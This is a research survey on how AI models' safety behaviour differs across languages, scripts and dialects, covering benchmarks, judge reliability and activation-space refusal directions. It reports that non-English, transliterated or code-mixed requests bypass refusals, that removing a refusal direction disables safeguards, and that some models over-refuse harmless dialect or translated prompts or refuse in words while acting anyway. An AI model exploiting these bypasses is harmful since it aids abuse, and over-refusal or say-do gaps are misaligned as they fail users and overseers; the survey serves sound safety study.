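Two larger open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so it should be easier for a model to read than Yoruba. A shortage of safety data might therefore explain the gap better than a failure to understand Pidgin, but the experiment did not vary either one.

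Oppong and colleagues report that models often misread or rephrased requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili instead of answering them. Qwen 2.5 frequently switched to another language, especially when the request was in Twi or Hausa, and less often when it was in Swahili. A test that sorts answers only into "refused" and "complied" can't correctly classify a response that just paraphrases the request.

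The judge may have the same weakness as the model. Faruna's test used a program that searches for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counts most answers under 20 words as refusals. It would miss a long, polite refusal in Igala and could count a short harmful answer as a refusal. Gaikwad's moderation model is less crude, but the 24% unsafe rate for Yoruba requests with context is based on six labels that no Yoruba speaker checked.

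Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested whether five open moderation systems, including two recent multilingual ones, could distinguish hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. For example, one message might use a slur as an attack while another used it with pride. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

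Safety tests cover other harms besides hate speech, and grading an answer is easier when the judge also has the original English request. Translating answers into English before grading avoids some of the problem. In their first trial, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human annotators agreed closely on translated answers, with a score of 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But both read the same translations, so neither could catch translation errors.

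*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, warns against treating its grades as certification because variance among its automated judges was so high. It also found that answers were less grammatical in most languages other than English, with Traditional Chinese a clear exception. Poor grammar makes answers harder to grade in the languages that automated judges are likely to process worst.

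Even a correctly identified refusal can be misleading. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a test in 12 Indian languages in which requiring answers in a fixed data format increased refusals but did not prevent harmful answers. Models that can operate software may also refuse in words but carry out the action anyway, a problem that *Lumen-bench* (2026) examines and calls the "say-do gap".

### What leading models do in other languages

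*Lumen-bench* compares each of 30 such models with itself on the same scenarios in English and four other languages, which prevents one very unsafe model from dominating the average. It finds evidence of more violations outside English for some combinations of language and instructions but not others. Many comparisons were ties, mostly because the model committed no violations in either language.

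*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a multilingual set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. A score of 1 is perfectly safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored an average of only 0.03 lower on the multilingual set, though three of them, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, scored slightly higher.

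Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell most, from 0.65 to 0.53. A quarter of the multilingual set is in English, so the model's average in the other three languages must be about 0.49, a drop of 0.16. A model can do well across four languages and still fail seriously in a language the benchmark omits, and a developer can more easily prepare safety data for three extra languages than for 78.

Governments have begun working together to test models in more languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with counterparts in countries including Japan, Kenya and the UK. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test safeguards against five categories of harm.

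### Refusing harmless requests

Poor coverage can also make a model too cautious. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tests two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, in English and 11 other languages. The tests include 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that were written to sound dangerous. One model refused harmful requests at a fairly stable rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. The other model refused too few harmful requests outside English.

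Sabadin and colleagues found that one of their five moderation systems had its highest rates of both wrongly flagging harmless messages and missing harmful ones in the same language. They also warn that if a tester counts only wrongly flagged messages, the language the system is worst at interpreting can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. This can happen because a system that recognizes almost nothing in a language will flag very little.

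Safety training can also make answers less useful without causing a refusal. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in four large open models. They compared each model with a version whose refusals they had disabled by removing a single direction from its weights. Both versions answered harmless requests that sound sensitive, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons that the version without safeguards wins:

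extra cost in a language = safety cost in that language − safety cost in English

If the version without safeguards won 40% of the comparisons in English and 55% in Korean, the extra disadvantage for Korean speakers would be 15 percentage points. The method compares two versions of one model because the model may write worse Korean than English with or without safeguards. It assumes that disabling refusals does not damage the model's Korean more than its English. Yoon and colleagues checked this assumption on harmless tasks.

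Yoon and colleagues tested Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and found that safeguards reduced helpfulness more in most of these languages than in English. They also measured how much the safeguards reduced unsafe answers to MultiJail's harmful requests. In most cases, speakers of the other languages got less protection than English speakers and lost more helpfulness, which they call a "double penalty". Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness in most of the models. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages only because its safeguards often failed to engage there.

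Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of harmless requests. On the two easier sets, the versions with and without safeguards refused about equally often, and much of the loss came from answers that were less practical or less thorough. Counting refusals would miss this second kind of loss. For example, a person asking in Vietnamese how to store household chemicals safely might receive a polite answer that lacks useful details.

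Adding safety data in more languages may not solve the problem. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on model-generated safety examples in several languages. The rate of unsafe answers to MultiJail fell by about 6 percentage points, and by 21 when the requests came with the malicious English prompt, but the researchers also found a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

All five languages in the study by Yoon and colleagues make up at least 0.1% of web pages, so the study cannot show whether the double penalty extends to languages like Igbo. They report that the cost was generally further from the English level in the languages with fewer resources. Thai, which has the smallest share of web pages among the five, was an exception in Llama 3.3, where it had slightly higher protection and a slightly higher cost. It is also the only one of the five that Meta officially supports for that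 model. Meta's published list of supported languages would have been a better guide than web share, which would have picked Thai as the least protected language.

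## What happens inside the model when a refusal fails

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and failed to act on it. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from the answer alone, but the two require different fixes. A model that can't recognize harm in a language needs to learn more about that language, while one that recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse may need only a small adjustment.

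Researchers look for evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of several thousand of these numbers for that token. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to a concept or a behavior. Much of this work began with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which used English requests to identify a direction that controls refusal. Removing that direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones.

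*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models represent harmfulness along a different direction in their activations than refusal. Shifting a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing whether the model internally classified the instruction as harmful. A model could therefore represent a request internally as harmful and still answer it.

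### Measuring harm inside the model

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = (H − N) / ‖H − N‖

H is the average activation for harmful requests and N the average for harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. A new request with activation h then gets a harmfulness score:

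score = h · v

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If harmful English requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful English request then scores 6.4 and the average harmless one scores 1.4. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4. A harmful Swahili request at (3, 2) scores 3.6, and a harmless one at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.7. The harmful request still scores well above the harmless one, but both fall below 4, so the model answers both. If all Swahili requests followed this pattern, the AUC for detecting harm in Swahili would be 1, but the model would refuse none of the requests.

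### Lower harm scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues found something close to this pattern in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each model on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in 23 languages, using Google Translate for every language except English. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource languages.

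These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests in some of the languages.

| Language | Resource level | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Japanese | High | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Greek | Medium | 76.6% | 94.4% | 75.2% |
| Swahili | Low | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Amharic | Low | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
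| Yoruba | Low | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |

Gemma refused harmful requests almost as often in Swahili as in Japanese, while Qwen refused them less than a third as often in Swahili as in Japanese. Llama refused less often in Japanese than in Greek, although Japanese has far more web pages. Qwen refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in Swahili, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests, so it was barely distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

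The true refusal rates may be slightly lower than reported. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, and human annotators disagreed with 45 of the 600 labels they checked in low-resource languages. In 32 of those cases, GPT-4o-mini had labeled an answer a refusal and the annotators had not.

Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. They first checked that it plays a causal role by removing it at a middle layer. Refusals of harmful requests in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

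They then scored requests in the other languages with the same direction. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far better than chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower average scores, which made them less likely to reach the range where the models refuse. Adding the direction to the activations restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount of it than high-resource ones.

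The paper's title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, goes further than this evidence. A lower harmfulness score could itself indicate weaker recognition. The direction may also partly measure a tendency to refuse, because Aziz and colleagues computed it the way others compute the refusal direction and chose the layer where removing it reduced refusals most. They conclude, more narrowly than the title, that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

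The choice of requests may also make harm look easier to detect than it is. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and similar sets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so a direction could separate requests about weapons from requests about recipes by topic alone. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording. Harm was still detectable in better-covered languages, but detection was little better than chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. In the languages with the thinnest coverage, the model may fail to recognize that a request is harmful.

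### Repairing refusals with 64 examples

If requests in low-resource languages mainly score too low, a different threshold for each language should help. In the toy example, a threshold of 2 would separate the two Swahili requests. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones were often enough to improve the threshold. Adjusting the threshold on the existing direction usually worked better than computing a new direction from so few examples. The models therefore seem to carry over some information about harm from high-resource languages.

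The full repair leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a small classifier to score each request along ten directions drawn from the high-resource languages. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations to encourage a refusal. If it labels the request harmless, the method removes that direction to prevent an unnecessary refusal.

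The table shows the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that refused everything would score 0.

| Model | No repair | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
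| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The 64 examples mattered most for Llama, which did worse than before when the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages. Across the three models, this repair reached an average gap of 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 for the best rival method, which was given the same data. Another rival method led to refusals of over half of the harmless requests.

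The repair closes much more of the gap between languages in some models than in others. Gemma's average refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 70% to 91%, close to its 94.5% in high-resource languages. Llama's rose from 33% to 48%, still far below its 83.5% in high-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues also examined the harmful requests that the repaired models still answered. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labeled 94% of these as harmless, so a better classifier or threshold could fix most of them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68% of them as harmful, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. The problem was worst in Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful requests but Qwen still answered more than half of them after the direction was added. When Qwen answers a request that the classifier has caught, something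 later in the model must also be failing, and a new threshold would not fix it.

The repaired models scored about the same as the originals on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is weak evidence that the repair does no damage, because the original models had little accuracy to lose. The test normally has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and the original models scored only 23% to 35% in the four low-resource languages tested.

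The method also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia. Native speakers wrote or edited the requests, some of which concern local matters such as regional separatism and religious sensitivities. Without the repair, the models refused only 6% to 16% of the requests, even though Indonesian is a high-resource language by web share. With it, they refused 60% to 89%. On the requests about regional sensitivities, the models more often failed to refuse even after the classifier had detected the harm. The direction may carry over less well to culture-specific subjects.

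### Do languages share a refusal direction?

The repair works only if the refusal direction from high-resource languages has the same effect in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found strong evidence for this among languages in which models already refuse reliably. They computed refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. Removing the English, German, Chinese or Thai direction sharply reduced refusals in the other languages.

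Even if the direction is shared across languages, models still fail in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. The two groups form distinct clusters in English but overlap more in other languages, and the harmful requests that get past the safeguards lie between them. When the researchers shifted the activations of these requests towards those of requests the model had refused, the model refused nearly all of the requests it had previously let through.

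Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only language in the study with very little web text, so it is unclear whether other such languages would behave the same way.

Oppong and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

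retained share = (r · e) / (e · e) × 100%

Here e is the English difference and r is the difference in the other language. With e = (4, 3) from the earlier example, r = (2, 1.5) points in the same direction as e and is half as long, so it retains 50%. r = (−3, 4) is as long as e but perpendicular to it, so it retains nothing.

Across three models, the retained share for directly translated prompts was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave similar results.

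### Can a weaker signal explain the disagreement?

Wang, Aziz and Oppong might all be right if languages share a direction but low-resource languages produce a weaker signal along it. That would explain why the English direction still works in other languages and why harm scores are low in low-resource ones. It would also reduce the retained share.

However, the measurements by Oppong and colleagues show that the difference changes in direction as well as strength. The retained share equals the cosine between the two differences (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) multiplied by their relative length. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the difference was about 59% as long as the English one. For Twi in Qwen, the relative length was almost the same, at about 60%, but the cosine was only 0.14, so the retained share was below 9%.

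A weak shared signal could still produce a low cosine if the harmful and harmless prompts also differed in other ways. Suppose a language retains a tenth of the English difference, (0.4, 0.3), and an unrelated contrast between the prompts adds (−1.5, 2). The total, (−1.1, 2.3), has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the English difference, even though the model still has a weak harm signal.

The harmless prompts in this study came from different datasets. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of English–Twi translations, and those in the other languages from general instruction data. The comparison is therefore likely to include unrelated differences, and may partly reflect the prompts' format or subject. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the same requests into every language.

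The difference in data may also explain why the two studies got different results for Swahili in the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. Oppong and colleagues report a retained share of about −1%, which means harmful prompts scored slightly lower along the English direction than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues, however, could detect harm in Swahili far better than chance. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 15, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference.

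Other evidence from Oppong and colleagues is also weaker than it looks. They report cosines of 0.95 or more between directly translated and locally adapted prompts, but they subtracted the same harmless average from both, which makes the results more alike. Their main example of a model that understands a harmful request without refusing it is Mistral's fluent answer in Swahili, but the accompanying note records only limited understanding. They describe their evidence as correlational and recommend experiments that intervene on the activations.

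Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, ran such experiments on a larger Qwen2.5 model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with in all three languages:

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after adding the English direction |
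|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction therefore has a strong effect even in languages where the model almost never refuses on its own. However, removing a direction computed from Bashkir requests had almost no effect on refusals in English. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusals in any language, although removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%.

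In this model, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for English, but the two were more closely aligned at later layers. For Tajik, the closest alignment was at an earlier layer. A study that examines only one layer could therefore miss a signal that exists at another layer.

These experiments suggest that models have a largely shared refusal mechanism, and that text in languages with little training data activates it weakly or at the wrong point. The shared-direction account fits the results of Wang and Aziz well. It fits Ivanova's results only if the signal can shift between layers, and it fully explains Oppong's negative values only if the mismatched prompts caused them.

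### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Refusal is only one part of how a model behaves as an assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* examines a broader direction, the "Assistant Axis", in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. To find it, the researchers asked the model 50 questions in its normal state, then again in each of 30 roles, such as an alien, a soldier or a doctor. They subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average in the normal state, and repeated this in 31 languages.

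The axes differed considerably between languages. Their cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so random variation does not explain why the Swahili axis was so far from the English one.

The researchers correlated three properties of each language with its share of Common Crawl. The first column below gives the correlation for the cosine between the language's axis and the English axis. The second is for the length of the language's axis, which shows how far the normal state is from role-play. The third is for the position of the normal state along the English axis, with higher values closer to the assistant end.

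| Model | Cosine with English | Length of axis | Position of normal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

In languages with less web text, the assistant state was less like its English counterpart and more like the role-play state. The pattern appeared in all three models but was weaker in Llama.

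Fertility could account for some of this, because averaging over many small word fragments might blur the activations. The researchers measured it in tokens per character to include languages written without spaces. In Qwen3, its correlation with the cosine was −0.875, stronger than that of web share, so an outsider who wanted to predict only the cosine would have done better with fertility. But web share carries information that fertility does not. In a regression that included both, web share still predicted the cosine and the length of the axis, while fertility predicted only the cosine.

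Chinese was an exception to this pattern, with an axis whose cosine with the English one was 0.62, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its axis was also unlike those of the other languages. Yet it was the longest of all 31, and the model's normal state in Chinese was closer to the English assistant end than in any other non-English language. The extra Chinese text that Alibaba probably used could explain the length and position. The paper suggests that the unusual direction may come from training the model to follow rules on politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, but does not test this.

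The exception shows why similarity to English is a risky measure of safety. The researchers also gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, with a prompt telling it to play an amoral character. Without any intervention, it gave clear and useful help with these requests 51% of the time on average, but never in Chinese. A prediction based on low cosine similarity to English would have ranked Chinese among the riskier languages.

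Shifting activations along the axis changes behavior. A shift towards the assistant end lowered the rate of harmful assistance from 51% to 23%. A shift the other way had a larger effect with each language's own axis than with the English one, but only by about 2 percentage points. The differences in direction between the axes seem to matter much less in practice than their low cosine similarities might suggest.

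A threshold set in English can also trigger wrongly in other languages. One proposed safeguard sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis and pushes the model back whenever it falls below that level. When the minimum was calibrated in English, the model's normal state fell below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore alter ordinary behavior in all of them, most of all in those with the least web text.

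### Predicting failures from internal scores

Unlike web share, an internal score taken from a model's activations can differ between models. Gemma and Qwen refuse at very different rates in Swahili, and such a score could in principle reflect that difference.

How well a measurement inside the model predicts failed refusals depends largely on which score researchers choose. The AUC for detecting harm is a poor predictor, because Aziz and colleagues found high values even in languages where the models rarely refuse. The separation between harmful and harmless requests has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which is higher when each request lies closer to its own group than to the other. In Llama 3.1, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. In the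 five languages that Ivanova compared, compliance was higher where silhouette scores were lower, except that Bashkir and Tajik were in the reverse order.

The position of harmful requests relative to the range where a model refuses looks like a more promising predictor, since it is closer to the apparent cause of the failures. Aziz and colleagues show that this position falls in low-resource languages as a group. They do not test whether the size of the fall predicts each language's refusal rate, which a forecast would require.

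Measuring the position also requires a set of harmful and harmless requests in the language, and anyone who has those requests could test the model on them directly. The internal score would save the work of judging the answers, which would help in languages where automated judges are unreliable. But it would be closer to an easier test than to a forecast made before testing, and a poor translation could distort it just as it can distort a refusal rate.

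Outsiders can calculate these scores only for models with open weights. For closed models, they must rely on the developer or assume that an open model behaves similarly. That assumption is hard to defend when Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of similar size differ so much in the same language.

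## Unusual scripts, mixed languages and rare subjects

Some forms of writing can be rare even in a language with plenty of text. About 250 million people speak Bangla (Bengali). Online they write it in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu, and the language's share of web pages does not show how much text exists in each form. If having little training data in one form weakens refusals, a model might refuse a harmful request in Bangla script but answer the same request in Latin letters. It might also fail in unfamiliar settings, such as tasks that use software tools, or on specialist subjects.

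### Refusals in 18 languages and several scripts

In July 2026, Ifebi and colleagues used their Minionese benchmark to compare written forms of harmful requests. They gave 385 requests from AdvBench to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each request appeared in 18 languages and four forms: an ordinary translation, a translation that reads like machine translation, a version in a different script, and a version mixed with English.

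The benchmark divides the languages into four tiers by resource level. The first includes English and Spanish. The second consists of Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese, and the third of Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The fourth includes Yoruba and Guaraní. The table shows how often each model mainly refused.

| Model | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
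| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

These percentages appear to be shares of combinations of language and written form, not of individual requests. The third tier has 16 combinations, so 31% would be 5 of them and 50% would be 8.

The sharp fall between the second and third tiers depends partly on how the researchers grouped the languages. Indonesian counts as high-resource by web share, and Swahili counts as low-resource. In ordinary translation, Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili requests, and Llama failed to refuse 15% of the Hindi ones. If Swahili moved to the fourth tier, the third-tier figures could rise to at most 42% for Llama and Aya and 67% for Qwen, so the fall would be less steep but still clear.

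Models can also fail in second-tier languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. In Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

Changing the script had a very different effect from changing the language. The table gives the share of harmful requests that a model did not refuse.

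| Language and model | Ordinary translation | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, Aya | 14% | 98% |
| Hindi, Llama | 15% | 99% |
| Yoruba, Qwen | 75% | 0% |

Refusal rates fell sharply in languages that normally use a non-Latin script, including some with a great deal of web text. The models refused almost everything in French and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more here than resource level. They think a harmful request in an unfamiliar script may produce no usable harm signal inside the model, whereas an ordinary translation into a third-tier language produces one too weak to trigger a refusal.

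The Yoruba result is hard to explain because Yoruba already uses Latin letters. Converting it to Latin letters should change little, so Qwen's rate should have stayed near 75%. Its fall to zero may reflect an error in the test. The rise in Korean and Hindi is more credible because similar rises appear in several languages and models.

Mixing a language with English weakened refusals at every resource level. When requests mixed Yoruba with English, Aya failed to refuse 62% of them and Llama failed to refuse 82%. The English in these requests probably helped the models understand them, which would explain why resource level made less difference.

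### When a missing refusal is not a harmful answer

Minionese counts an answer as a successful attack if a moderation model does not classify it as a refusal. It filters out very short answers and answers in the wrong language, but a fluent Yoruba paragraph unrelated to the request would still count as a successful attack.

This could greatly inflate the rates. Minionese reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the ordinary Yoruba translations. Gaikwad's test of the same model labeled only about 9% of answers to harmful Yoruba requests unsafe, though it used different requests and its labels may have missed some harm. Many of the answers in the Minionese test were probably neither refusals nor useful to an attacker.

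The benchmark's results for the lowest tier also conflict. Aya's reported compliance rate there is 95%, but the reported mean for ordinary translations is about 35%. These results are better evidence that refusals weaken than of how often the models gave harmful help.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports a human review of 44 answers in which models did not properly refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some unsafe content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 redirected the user to something safe.

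### Bangla in three written forms

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) judges answers in more detail. It gave six models the same prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture with another language. The models first classified 2,049 prompts by severity, then answered the 1,351 that were not safe. An answer counted as appropriate if it replied usefully to a merely offensive prompt, or if it refused or safely redirected a harmful one.

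| Average over six models | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts labeled safe | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Appropriate answers | 78.3% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Harmful requests the model complied with | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |

Latin letters made the models worse at recognizing harm and at answering appropriately, but the average rate of harmful compliance hardly changed. Compliance rose from about 36% to 41% in four of the models and fell from about 36% to 20% in the other two, Command A+ and the Bangla-specialized TigerLLM. Those two also gave far fewer appropriate answers to offensive prompts, so they probably complied less because they understood less.

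The compliance rates include some fairly harmless answers. For harmful requests in Bangla script, the rates of appropriate and compliant answers add up to about 114%, so the AI judges must have labeled at least 14% of the answers as both.

Mixed-language text had much less effect here than in Minionese. Latin letters do not help attackers in every study. Kabir and colleagues cite a test of South Asian languages in which attacks in Latin letters or mixed languages succeeded less often when the models had to answer in a fixed data format.

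The same team also varied the safety training by training versions of a small classifier on the same prompts, changing only the written form. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 score over the four severity labels, where 100 is perfect.

| Written form in training | Score on Bangla script | Score on mixed text | Score on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
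| Mixed languages | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

This is unusually direct evidence that safety-training coverage matters. Performance more than halved when the training examples used Bangla script and the test used Latin letters, although the language and content stayed the same. The underlying model's pretraining data included text converted between scripts, so some pretraining coverage of Latin-letter text was not enough. However, the result comes from a classifier, and a chat model might transfer its safety training better. A program also produced the Latin-letter prompts without human checks, so they may differ from what people write.

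*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* found a similar problem in chat models. Safety training on harmful examples translated into Modern Standard Arabic increased every tested model's refusals in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. But every model still refused fewer than 90% of the harmful Arabizi prompts, and three refused fewer than 55%. The study had no comparison model trained on Arabizi examples, so the choice of training data is only a likely cause of the remaining failures.

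A widely used language can therefore have thin coverage in one of its written forms, and most signs of poor coverage would not reveal this. Even a search for under-trained tokens would find few in Bangla written in Latin letters, because it can share its tokens with English. Measuring perplexity separately on each written form would be more informative, at least about pretraining.

### When the model can fetch a web page

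The setting of a request may also be rare in safety training. Most refusal tests ask for a written answer, but many models can now use tools. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with the task. A model could decline or fetch the page. If it fetched it, it received a stored copy and wrote an answer, which an AI judge rated for harm.

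The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in six other languages. Eighty of the requests concerned copyrighted text, and the models usually fetched the page for those even in English. The rate was still higher in the other languages without those eighty requests. It was also higher in the other languages when the researchers let four closed models look for a page themselves.

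The four closed models fetched the page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so a general tendency to use the tool more in Igbo does not explain the increase.

Fetching a page does no harm if the model then refuses to help. But in the closed models, 17.7% of scored requests in English led to both a fetch and a harmful answer, compared with 28% to 55% in the other languages.

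The decision to fetch and the harm in the final answer varied differently with a language's resource level. The closed models fetched pages only slightly more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, but far more often in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In another test, the researchers kept the request in English and told the models which language to answer in. Requiring Chinese or Hindi instead of English raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points, while requiring Igbo or Swahili raised it by only 1.4. The models may have been fluent enough in Chinese and Hindi to give more harmful help.

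Weak comprehension again made some models look safer. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, could identify the aim of only 10% of the Igbo requests. When these models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automated audit classified 18% of their non-harmful answers as real refusals and attributed 79% to language difficulties or a failure to produce a usable answer.

Script had a larger effect than language in the closed models. They fetched pages for 39.1% of harmful requests in English, 43.9% in Chinese characters and 74.4% in Chinese written with Latin letters. For Hindi, the rate rose from 43.4% in its own script to 69.7% in Latin letters. The conversion followed formal spelling systems, so everyday spellings might give different results.

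Nawal and colleagues also translated the requests back into English before the model decided whether to fetch a page. This removed about two thirds of the closed models' gap between Igbo and English. The remaining gap may come from meaning lost in translation.

The study does not show that safety training lacked examples with tools, because the researchers could not inspect the training data. Models may instead treat opening a page as less harmful than writing instructions. Conversation length may also matter. *PowerBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Marx and Dunaiski in which language affected the rate of harmful output in conversations of several turns but not in single requests. Other studies have found that language has a large effect in single requests, so a rare setting is at most one of several causes.

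### Dialects and local subjects

A dialect can be scarce in safety training even if the standard language is common, which may cause too many refusals. *Mizan* (2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 ordinary comprehension questions in the dialect, citing rules about harmful cyber content, but refused none in Modern Standard Arabic. The other 26 systems, including two from the same family without its extra safeguards, refused nothing. The safeguards may have flagged unfamiliar words as harmful, though six refusals by one system are limited evidence.

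Scarce data does not explain every error with dialects. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, although English is the best-covered language. Human annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from the labels, and adding more text with the same faulty labels would not remove it.

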